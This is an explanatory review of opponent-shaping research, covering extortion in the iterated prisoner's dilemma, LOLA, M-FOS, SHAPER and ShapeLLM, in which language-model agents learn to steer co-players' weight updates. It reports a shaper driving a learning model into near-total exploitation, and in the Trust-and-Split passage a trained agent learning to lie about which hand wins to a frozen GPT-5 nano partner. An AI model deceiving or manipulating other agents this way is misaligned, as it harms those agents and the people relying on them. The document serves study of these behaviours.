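# Opponent shaping and co-player awareness in language-model agents

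## What does it mean to shape a co-player, and how can a language model be shaped?

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error while they interact. A shaping agent chooses its actions both for their immediate payoff and for their effect on how another agent learns or adapts. The two agents' interests may conflict, align, or do both in part, so "co-player" is more accurate than "opponent", which remains mainly in the names of methods. Researchers developed the idea from 2017 onwards with small neural networks playing simple games. More recently they have applied it to language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads a description of a situation and writes the next move.

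An agent has co-player awareness if it infers from the interaction what strategy its co-player follows, or how the co-player learns, and uses the inference to choose its actions. Awareness does not require shaping. For example, an agent may recognize that its co-player cooperates unconditionally and defect, without trying to change the co-player's behavior.

### The repeated dilemma

The usual test bed is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), see what the other did, and play again. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models on a version with these payoffs, the player's own first:

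| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point, whatever the co-player does, and raises the co-player's score by 3. In a single round, a self-interested player therefore defects, and two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

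Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a co-player can now respond to earlier moves. Reciprocity means cooperating with cooperators and withdrawing cooperation from defectors. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Over twenty rounds against tit-for-tat, a constant cooperator collects 60 points and a constant defector only 23. A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects gets 61. If both players know when the game ends, that extra point gives them a reason to defect in the last round, and cooperation starts to unravel from there. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarises the standard analysis, in which mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite and known, while cooperative equilibria exist if players cannot foresee the end.

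Learning agents have trouble finding those equilibria. A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that two naive learners with random starting policies learn to defect with high probability. A random co-player's next move hardly depends on what the learner just did, so cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by a point and earns nothing in return. Because both learn to defect at the same time, neither meets a partner that rewards cooperation.

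Shaping needs more than one episode, where an episode is one repeated game of a set number of rounds. It takes place over a trial, a series of episodes between which the co-player may update. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, a trial consists of five episodes of twenty rounds. The naive learner updates after each episode to improve its score in a single episode. The shaper updates only after the trial, using its total reward from all the episodes. If an early sacrifice teaches the co-player to cooperate later, the later gains count towards the shaper's reward and can outweigh the sacrifice.

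### Extortion, worked through

A player can get its co-player to cooperate and still keep most of the gains. For example, suppose a player bases each move only on the last round. It cooperates with probability 0.8 after both players cooperated (CC), 0.3 after it cooperated and its co-player defected (CD), 0.5 after it defected and its co-player cooperated (DC), and 0 after both defected (DD).

Suppose the co-player cooperates every time. Only CC and DC can then occur. If x is the long-run share of CC rounds, x = 0.8x + 0.5(1 − x), which gives x = 5/7. The first player averages 3 × 5/7 + 4 × 2/7, or about 3.29 a round, and the co-player 3 × 5/7, or about 2.14. Measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the first player's surplus is 16/7 and the co-player's 8/7, half as much. Yet the co-player does well to go on cooperating, since constant defection would leave it with 1. The same calculation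 for other co-players gives these long-run averages:

| Co-player's behaviour | Extortioner, per round | Co-player, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |

The two-to-one ratio holds in every row, trivially in the last two. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player can enforce such a ratio alone, whatever the other does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give an elementary proof, which for the strategy above runs like this. After each round, compute

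0.1 × (own payoff) − 0.2 × (co-player's payoff) + 0.1.

The result is −0.2 after CC, −0.7 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. Each number is the change in the player's probability of cooperating, counting the move just made as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The player therefore cooperates in the next round with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. A probability cannot keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game, and the expression must too. If P₁ and P₂ are the two players' average payoffs, then 0.1P₁ − 0.2P₂ + 0.1 = 0, which rearranges to P₁ − 1 = 2(P₂ − 1). Other constants give other ratios, and tit-for-tat is the limiting case in which the ratio is one and the players receive equal average payoffs.

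Every step a learner takes to raise its own payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much, and the learner's best response is to always cooperate. But an extortioner gains nothing from a co-player that refuses to give in. It earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, as the table shows, and Hilbe and colleagues point out that two extortioners playing each other both get a surplus of zero.

People yield to extortion more often than one might expect. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies. Once they had had time to learn, they cooperated about as much with extortionate strategies as with generous ones. The extortionate strategies outperformed the generous ones when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer. Some people resist, however. The Cooperative AI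 Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes players who accept losses to punish an unfair partner, and reports no such behaviour in the learning algorithms that faced a shaper.

Adapting more slowly than a co-player can also be an advantage. Hilbe and colleagues simulated two populations, hosts and the symbionts living in them, that evolve at different rates while playing the dilemma. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts ended up as extortioners with over 90% of the surplus on average. An extortioner has to resist changing its strategy, because once its partner has learned to always cooperate, it is tempted to defect outright. The trial structure creates the same asymmetry in training, because the co-player updates after every episode while the shaper keeps its weights fixed until the trial ends.

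### From LOLA to SHAPER

Extortion is a fixed rule worked out by hand. The first shaping algorithms were attempts to make an agent discover this kind of influence for itself. The scores below use the payoffs from that work, which are 0, −1, −2 and −3 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2.

Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds one term to the naive learner's update. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters (the adjustable numbers in their networks), V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The naive learner moves θ₁ along ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its return after the co-player's next learning step,

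V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁, because what the co-player learns depends on how the first player behaves. Differentiating through it gives the extra term, which up to the step sizes is

(∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first factor measures how much player 1 would gain if player 2's parameters moved in a given direction. The second measures how much player 1 can shift player 2's learning in that direction by changing its own behaviour. When Foerster and colleagues trained two LOLA agents together on the dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, whereas two naive learners had learned to defect.

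In its basic form, the method needs the co-player's parameters, although Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from observed behaviour. It looks only one learning step ahead and assumes the co-player is a naive learner. That assumption is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), a later refinement, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn.

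Second derivatives become a serious obstacle with language models. The term ∇₁∇₂V₂ has one entry for each pairing of one player's parameter with the other's, so two models with two billion parameters each give 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. The update uses only the product of this matrix with a vector, so a program does not need to build the full matrix. It must still estimate the product from sampled games, and such estimates are notoriously noisy.

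Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the derivatives. Their method, M-FOS, treats shaping as a longer game played on top of the ordinary one, in which each move is a whole episode of the dilemma. The state is the pair of policies from the previous episode, the action is the policy to use in the next one, and the reward is the score of that episode. Between moves, the co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule. The shaper trains by trial and error over runs of a hundred episodes, and it doesn't need to know that rule because it observes how the co-player's policy changes.

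Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and pushed the co-player down to −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection. No extortion strategy could hold a co-player below the mutual-defection level for long, since the co-player could defect. Lu and colleagues explained the result by the learner's small updates, which were too slow to keep up with M-FOS's changes in strategy. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the co-player had become cooperative, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. When they replaced the naive learner with a co-player that could compute its best reply to M-FOS's next policy, the exploitation shrank to true extortion. The two players' payoffs then fell close to a straight line, and M-FOS scored −0.71.

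M-FOS also beat LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result is fragile, because a version trained by gradient methods only drew, at −1.03 to −1.02. Two M-FOS agents trained together reached cooperation, at about −1.01, on a schedule that started each against naive learners and phased these out. The same method thus produces exploitation or reciprocity depending on which opponents it trains against, a contrast that *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also draws.

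M-FOS is hard to apply to language models because of its two-level design. In the matrix games, the upper level outputs the lower level's policy directly, which is practical only because a policy that looks at one past round needs a handful of numbers. Outputting a language model's weights this way would be impractical. For a larger game, Lu and colleagues had the upper network produce a short vector that conditions the lower one, but this still requires training two networks together, each with its own kind of action.

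Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) merged the two levels in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their agent, SHAPER, is a single recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (a running memory) from each step to the next. SHAPER keeps this state across the episodes of a trial and resets it only when the trial ends. The state therefore holds both what happened in the current episode, which the agent needs in order to reciprocate, and how the co-player's behaviour has changed across episodes, which it needs in order to shape.

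In a finite version of the dilemma, SHAPER scored −0.1 a round against naive learners, who scored −2.8. In the same setting, M-FOS scored −0.6 and the naive learners −2.3. To test whether memory across episodes helped, Khan and colleagues had the co-player stop learning after two episodes without warning. The co-player can then no longer be shaped, so the right response is to exploit its fixed policy. SHAPER changed its play and averaged −0.8, while a version that lost its memory between episodes averaged −1.25. Shaping could also benefit the co-player. In a grid-world version of the dilemma, which has its own scale of rewards, SHAPER earned 22.4 and the naive learner 21.5, while two naive learners playing each other earned 5.6 each.

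Khan and colleagues also found that such scores can mislead. In another grid game, where players collect coins, an experienced agent could grab every coin before a beginner reached any. Its high score was then no evidence that it had taught the beginner anything, because the beginner had had no chance to learn. The researchers recommend first checking that the co-player can learn against a competent but naive partner.

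The obstacle to using SHAPER with language models is that most are transformers, which have no hidden state of this kind to carry over from one game to the next. Any memory across episodes has to be in the text of the model's input, so ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues' adaptation of these methods, includes a written summary of earlier play there.

### How a language model learns from play

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a pretrained language model on rewards. In the dilemma, the prompt gives the rules and some record of past moves, the model writes a token such as "C" or "D", and the payoff is the reward. Training makes a choice more likely if it turned out better than the agent's average in that situation, and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference between the choice's result and that average is called its advantage, and the common algorithms vary mostly in how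 they estimate it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value function alongside the policy to predict future return, and measures advantage against that prediction. It also clips each update so one batch of games cannot move the policy far. With language models, practitioners usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model's output.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's score with the group's mean. If four games score 20, 30, 30 and 40 points, the mean is 30, so the last game has an advantage of +10 and the first has −10. Implementations often divide these advantages by the group's standard deviation.

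Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this practical by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to some of them, called the adapter. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, which has four million entries, a rank-2 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 8,000 entries in total. Adapters would also greatly shrink LOLA's matrix of second derivatives, so its size is the weakest of the objections to using LOLA on language models. The estimates would still be noisy, and LOLA would still need to know the co-player's parameters.

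### Two channels

All three older methods aim at a co-player that changes its parameters. This kind of change, called in-weight learning, is the first channel through which an agent can shape a language model. The shaper's moves determine which choices earn the co-player good payoffs, and those payoffs determine its next update. The co-player then starts the next episode with slightly different weights or a slightly different adapter. Clipping and the drift penalty keep each update small, so the shaper's influence has to build up over many updates.

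The second channel is in-context adaptation, which changes a model's behaviour without updating its parameters. A language model's output depends on its whole input, which can grow with every round of a repeated game. A model that reads ten rounds in which each defection drew a defection may start to cooperate in the eleventh. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Nasser and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of adaptation also leaves an agent open to extortion. LOLA's extra term does not capture it. When the co-player's weights are frozen, its learning step Δθ₂ is zero, so the formula implies that there is nothing to influence, even though the co-player's behaviour may be changing from round to round.

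Taken literally, in-context adaptation includes even tit-for-tat, which responds to the last move with fixed parameters. A model's behavior is more informative when its response to the same last round changes as the history gets longer, because only then has the history changed how the model plays.

An experimenter can test whether a co-player was shaped through its weights or its context. A change in behaviour that survives when the prompt is wiped and a new game starts is in the weights, while one that appears with the weights frozen comes from the context. The design of the prompt matters as much as the training algorithm. Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learners were given only the rules and the latest pair of moves, which left them little room to adapt in context, so lasting changes in their play had to come from weight updates. Their shaper was also given a summary of the whole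 trial, and it used this context to steer the other model's weights. This counts as shaping through weights because the channel is defined by how the co-player changes.

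## What happens when language models learn repeated dilemmas by ordinary reinforcement learning?

Language models trained this way mostly learn to defect, because defection earns more points. Suppose a player gets 3 points if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. Defection therefore earns exactly 1 point more at every value of p, and a learner that samples enough games will discover this however often its co-player cooperates.

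The calculation changes if the co-player's next move depends on the player's last one. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability p after the player cooperated and p − d after the player defected, so d measures how strongly it responds. Defecting still gains 1 point now, but it loses 3d points on average in the next round, because the player scores 3 points more when the co-player cooperates, whatever the player does. If γ is the discount factor, the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one, cooperating scores more overall when 3γd is greater than 1. For a player who weighs both rounds equally, d must be above one third, and tit-for-tat meets this condition with d = 1. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes more generally that cooperation in a game with no known end also depends on the player's patience.

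In self-play, where a model trains against itself, both sides may start with d near zero, in which case they drift into defection as the early naive learners did. Neither side gains by reciprocating alone. Defecting against a defector loses no points, but cooperating with a cooperator gives up a point each time, which is worthwhile only if the co-player's later moves respond to it. One side would have to keep giving up points until the other learned to respond, and a learner that treats its co-player as fixed doesn't take that effect on the other's learning into account.

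### Three games for language models

Language models might escape this trap because they don't start from random play. Pretraining on human text and instruction tuning give them something like social norms. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep those norms when trained by reinforcement learning on three ten-round games.

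One is an iterated prisoner's dilemma whose prompt never names the game and labels the moves A and B, which makes it harder for a model to repeat what textbooks recommend. A lone defector gets 5 points here instead of 4, so defecting against a co-player that cooperates with fixed probability p now gains 1 + p points a round, which increases the more often the co-player cooperates. If a model cooperates 90% of the time, whatever the other side does, its copy gains 1.9 points a round by defecting, compared with 1.1 if the model cooperated 10% of the time. Starting out cooperative therefore doesn't protect a model unless it also retaliates. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a co-player that otherwise always cooperates would have to punish about three defections in four to make a single defection unprofitable.

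Split No-Comm is a bargaining game without messages. In each round two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, both agents see all the values, and they value at least one type of item differently. Each agent bids for between 0 and 10 of each type. If the two bids for a type add up to ten or less, both agents get what they bid for. Otherwise the split rule divides the ten items in proportion to the bids, so an agent receives

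10 × (own bid) / (sum of both bids).

If both agents bid 10, each gets 10 × 10/20, or 5 items. If one bids 10 and the other bids 0, the first gets all ten. Raising a bid never reduces an agent's share, so in a single round a self-interested agent bids 10 for everything. When both do this, each gets fifteen items with an average value of 5.5, or 82.5 points. If they instead gave each item to whoever valued it more and split any they valued equally, each would average 127.5 points, assuming every permitted set of values is equally likely.

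Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide, but it adds private information and conversation. The two agents get different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. An agent with paper can't tell whether it has the winning hand until it knows whether the other holds rock or scissors, so each agent sends one message in its own words before they bid. Both then see the hands and the bids, so they can catch a lie and respond in the next round.

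Suppose the agent with the winning hand bids 10. If the other agent bids 0, the winner scores 100 and the other scores 0. If the other also bids 10, the winner scores 50 and the other scores 5. The greedy bid therefore earns the agent who makes it 5 points and reduces the co-player's score by 50. Since each agent wins half the time, each averages 50 points a round when they share by value and 27.5 when both are greedy.

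### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters, using a method they first called multi-agent RLOO and now call multi-agent GRPO. Standard GRPO compares several continuations of the same starting text. In a game with many rounds, this would require branching at every move, so the number of games would grow exponentially. They instead ran groups of games from the same random seed, so that every game in a group dealt the same values or hands. The advantage of a move is the player's discounted return from that round onwards, minus the average of that return in the group's other games.

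A move therefore gets credit for what the co-player does later in the same game, including any retaliation, but not for changing how the co-player will play after its next update. Both players use the same weights, but this does not make the learner consider the other player's interests, because the update credits each move only with the return of the player who made it.

In the disguised dilemma, all the models began above the greedy level of 1 point a round and gradually fell towards it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy level for a while and then fell back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and little cooperation, and went directly to greedy strategies. By the end of training, agents in Split No-Comm were making the highest bid for every item, including those they valued less than their partner did.

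In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents stated their hands honestly and then each claimed all ten coins. The honesty probably survived because a lie changes no payoff when the co-player will claim all ten coins whatever it hears, so training doesn't push agents to change their messages. When the partner was a frozen GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that did act on such messages, a trained agent learned to misstate which hand wins.

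The result in Trust-and-Split is the most surprising of the three, because reciprocity should have been easier to sustain there. An agent that takes 5 points with a losing hand risks 50 in the next round. This risk arises only if the co-player has the losing hand in that round, since a winner bids 10 anyway, but that happens half the time. With the game's discount factor of 0.96, a response of about d = 0.21 would be enough to deter the greedy bid. The models became greedy anyway, which suggests that they hardly responded to each other's bids, or responded too erratically for the learner to detect.

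Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length, so cooperation is unlikely to have unravelled backwards from a known last round. Letting the model play half its games against stored earlier versions of itself did not help either, perhaps because those versions were too similar. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from sequence models by training them against a diverse set of co-players, so reinforcement learning in these games does not always lead to defection.

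### Where newer models start

The models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and a frontier model may behave quite differently before training. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) measured how readily newer models help another agent when doing so reduces their own reward. In this game, an agent can either keep a local reward or give up reward to uncover a hazard in another agent's task. The study's fine-tuning rewarded prescribed moves and well-formed reasoning instead of payoffs, so it is not a replication, but it gives an idea of how much models' starting behaviour varies.

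In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how much the agent gave up by helping and its share of the benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when doing so would have left it slightly worse off, and always helped when it would have gained slightly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. All the models could work out which choice gave them the higher payoff, so miscalculation does not explain why some helped at a loss.

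Fable 5 helped much less often when both agents played freely. It helped in 55.6% of cases when helping had no direct fee and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, compared with a local reward of 0.35. It is therefore hard to identify a single cooperative tendency even within one model, let alone across models, and measurements of untrained behaviour are a poor guide to how training on payoffs would change that behaviour.

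### Paying the model to be moral

If game payoffs teach a model to defect, a developer can reward something else. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025, first released in 2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma2-2b-it with intrinsic rewards, which score a move by a moral standard set in advance. One standard is deontological and judges the act itself, so the agent loses 3 points whenever it defects against a co-player who cooperated in the previous round. The other is utilitarian and rewards the agent with the sum of both players' payoffs.

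The game was the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt contained the payoff table, neutral labels for the two moves, the last pair of moves, and an instruction to get the highest possible score. That instruction stayed the same under every reward, so any difference in behaviour came from the training. Each run trained the agent for 1,000 PPO updates against either tit-for-tat or a second language model that was learning at the same time. The table shows the immediate gain from defecting under each reward and what the agent learned against tit-for-tat.

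| Reward | Gain from defecting after the co-player cooperated | Gain from defecting after the co-player defected | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | +1 | +1 | Defects |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 | Almost never defects on a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 | Cooperates |
| Payoff plus deontological penalty | −2 | +1 | Avoids defecting on a cooperator, but defects about half the time overall |

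The learned behaviour closely follows the immediate rewards. With the combined reward, the best move in each round is to copy the co-player's last move, which is tit-for-tat. Two players who copy each other keep repeating the pattern set by their opening moves, and Tennant and colleagues began each episode from a random state. That would explain why the agent trained with the combined reward cooperated and defected equally often across the five runs. Results were similar when the co-player was a second learning model, although the utilitarian and combined rewards led to somewhat more defection.

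The selfish agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat, which is a bad strategy in a long game. Tennant and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. By the calculation above, that can be true only if the agent gives the next round less than a third of the weight of the current one. Training probably gave later rounds no weight at all. The reward for a move is that round's payoff alone, and PPO software for language models usually treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode, so later retaliation would not discourage defection. Piche and colleagues' learners did take later rounds into account and still became greedy, so their result is stronger evidence against ordinary reinforcement learning.

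Tennant and colleagues also tried to undo selfish training. They rewarded the model with game payoffs for 500 updates, then with a moral reward for another 500. The agents became more cooperative, but by the end of training they still cooperated less than agents given moral rewards from the start. In later tests the two groups played similarly. Selfishness learned this way is at least partly reversible, and a longer second phase might have brought the agents to the same level of cooperation.

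### How far the lesson carries

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the models' moral behavior carried over to four other two-player games, with new labels for the moves and a co-player that moved at random. Agents with the deontological reward still almost never defected against a cooperator. Agents with the utilitarian reward cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In one of the new games, mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so their cooperation reduced the combined score they had been trained to raise. These agents had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to work out what would benefit both players.

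Further checks suggest that the agents had learned something even shallower, which was to favor a particular label or position in the payoff table. When the researchers kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish agents appeared moral and the moral ones got worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned to choose. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The selfish agents chose cooperation, which was now where defection had been during training. The test with new labels may not have been clean either, because it replaced "action1" and "action2" with "action3" and "action4", so a rule such as "take the lower number" would have carried over. When the prompt described an everyday version of the dilemma, about cleaning a shared flat, and gave no payoffs, choices moved closer to chance but still leaned in the trained direction.

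*MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the study's training and test games are too alike to prove that a moral framework generalised. The label and table-order results support that criticism, but some real transfer is still possible, since most of the other reorderings of the payoff table left behaviour largely unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can also change an agent's aims. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used examples generated from explicit utility functions to train a self-interested agent and a moral one. In trust games, where one player invests money with another who may return some of it, the moral agent invested and reciprocated at high rates. But both agents proposed equal splits in ultimatum games, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. An equal split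 can be a selfish choice if the proposer expects a lower offer to be rejected, so the same behaviour can come from different aims.

### A different aim is not a way to influence others

Moral rewards change an agent's goal but do not teach it to influence what a co-player learns, and a well-meaning agent can even train its partner to exploit it. An agent that cooperates regardless has d = 0, so a payoff-seeking learner gains a point each round by defecting and will eventually learn to defect every time. Piche and colleagues saw this in Trust-and-Split, where they trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards, the same idea as the utilitarian reward. These agents earned the maximum with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them and took the maximum for themselves.

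Tennant and colleagues' combined reward avoids some of this, because an agent that defects against defectors gives a far-sighted co-player a reason to cooperate. But the agent retaliates only because the penalty no longer applies and defecting earns one more point, so it would do the same to a co-player that could not learn. SHAPER, by contrast, changed its play when its co-player stopped learning.

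## Can a language model learn to steer another model's weight updates?

The main evidence that a language model can steer another model's weight updates comes from ShapeLLM, a method that Garcia Segura and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. In their experiments, one copy of a small model learned to score close to the maximum in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Another copy, learning alongside it, kept cooperating and scored almost nothing, which was less than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Extortion cannot push a competent learner below that guaranteed score, so part of the result probably comes from a weakness in how the co-player learned.

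### One trial, step by step

Both players start as gemma-2-2b-it, the two-billion-parameter Google model that Tennant and colleagues also trained. To fit the training on one graphics card, Garcia Segura and colleagues stored the frozen weights at 4-bit precision and trained rank-2 adapters on part of the attention layers, along with a value head that predicts future points. Each move is a single token, such as "C" or "D", with no written reasoning before it. Any other token is an illegal move. A player who makes one receives a penalty one point below the game's lowest payoff, and the round does not enter either player's record.

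A trial has five episodes of twenty rounds each. The models play five games in parallel, so each of the naive learner's PPO updates uses 100 rounds. The learner updates after each episode, while the shaper updates only once, at the end of the trial. The learner's fifth update comes after the last round, so only the first four can affect the reward that trains the shaper.

The shaper has no access to the co-player's weights. Its prompt contains the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome since the trial began, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". Together, the moves and counts serve the same purpose as the recurrent memory in Khan and colleagues' SHAPER.

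Counts of past outcomes keep the prompt short, since a full record would grow with every round, but they lose the order of events. Suppose the shaper always cooperates, and the learner cooperates for 40 rounds and then defects for 40. The counts are 40 CC and 40 CD, the same as if the learner had alternated throughout, and the shaper has no other memory, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. It can still work out how many rounds have been played by adding up the counts.

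### Exploiting a learner

After training, the researchers froze both models and had each pair play 100 games. The table gives average points per round, excluding rounds with illegal moves. The last column is calculated from the payoffs and gives the highest average that a co-player can secure whatever the shaper does.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player | Co-player's guaranteed payoff |
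|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Modified dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners ended in mutual defection. When a shaper replaced one of them, both models began by cooperating often. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the co-player cooperating, and finally withdrew most of what was left.

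The shaper may have been reciprocating, which would explain the middle phase. The learner was set to weight later rounds of an episode the same as the current one, so cooperating was the better choice as long as the shaper's response to defection passed the game's one-third threshold. This is a guess, because the published curves show how often each outcome occurred but not how the shaper's moves depended on the previous round.

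Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which each player picks heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Either player can guarantee an average of zero by choosing at random, and two naive learners stayed close to that. The shaper averaged 0.99, so it won about 99.5% of rounds, which is possible only if the co-player's choices had become almost completely predictable.

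In Chicken, the shaper can win without any such failure by the learner. Two players who both swerve get 2 points each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3, and if neither does, both lose 5. Two naive learners always settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, and each side won five of the ten runs. The shaper won all five of its runs because it stopped swerving early in training. The learner ended up swerving, which was its best reply to a player that goes straight, since it earned 1 point instead of losing 5.

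### Teaching a learner to cooperate

The same method can also help the co-player. In the stag hunt, players get 4 points each if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag therefore scores higher on average only if the other player does so more than half the time. If the co-player hunts stag 30% of the time, stag averages 1.2 points and hare 1.6, so a naive learner moves towards hare. Nine in ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare.

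A shaper gains more than those 0.4 points a round it gives up, because a co-player that learns to hunt stag raises the shaper's score from 1 to 4. With a shaper present, every run ended with both players hunting stag. The learner was also better off, so the shaper did not have to trick it.

For the modified dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the other payoffs unchanged. The learner still gains a point by defecting in any single round, and once it defects, the shaper does better by defecting too. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection. With a shaper, all the runs reached cooperation, and judging from the scores, both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds.

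The changed payoff makes retaliation easy for the shaper. When the learner cooperates, the shaper earns 6 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. When the learner defects, it earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The shaper therefore has an immediate reason to copy the learner's last move, much like the agent Tennant and colleagues trained with payoffs plus a moral penalty.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but they report that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Under the original payoffs, cooperating adds 2 to the sum whatever the other player does, so a shaper with this reward does best in any single round by cooperating. The learner can then defect and get 4 points while the shaper gets none.

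Over a whole trial, teaching could still increase the sum, because a round of mutual cooperation is worth 6 points and a round in which the learner exploits the shaper is worth only 4. But the shaper gives up 2 points each time it punishes a defection, and gains only 2 for each later round in which the punishment leads the learner to cooperate. In the modified dilemma, punishing a defector immediately earns the shaper a point. Rewarding an agent for the combined score can therefore make it worse at raising that score, because retaliation immediately lowers its reward.

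### Was it the longer view, or something simpler?

The shaper differs from a naive learner in several ways, any of which might explain its success. To test whether extra information was enough, the researchers trained two naive learners and gave one of them counts of the outcomes so far in the episode. They reset these counts between episodes, unlike the shaper's. In the dilemma and matching pennies, the learner with the counts did no better than before.

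Chicken was an apparent exception, but the result depended on the co-player's starting behaviour. The better-informed learner averaged 2.60 points to its co-player's 1.38 and won 80% of runs. It began with an advantage, since in 40% of rounds at the start of training it was already going straight while the co-player swerved. The researchers changed the co-player's starting behaviour by changing the letters that stood for its moves. The advantage then reversed, and the better-informed learner lost every run, 1.00 to 3.00. Against a co-player with those same letters, a shaper scored 2.99 points to the co-player's 1.01.

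That is the paper's most convincing control, because it starts the shaper from a position where a naive learner lost every time. But it doesn't account for learning speed. In the main chicken and dilemma experiments, the shaper had a tenth of the co-player's learning rate and updated less often. A slow learner may win at chicken simply because the other player gives way first, which is how the slower-evolving hosts won in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. The paper reports no test of a naive learner that has the shaper's learning rate and update schedule but is rewarded for one episode at a time. Such a test would separate the effect of slow learning from the effect of being rewarded across episodes.

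The shaper's slowness is a less likely explanation in matching pennies. Naive learners settled on fixed choices instead of random ones at the usual learning rate, so the researchers cut their rate to a tenth of that. This made the shaper's rate more than twice the naive learner's, although the shaper still updated less often.

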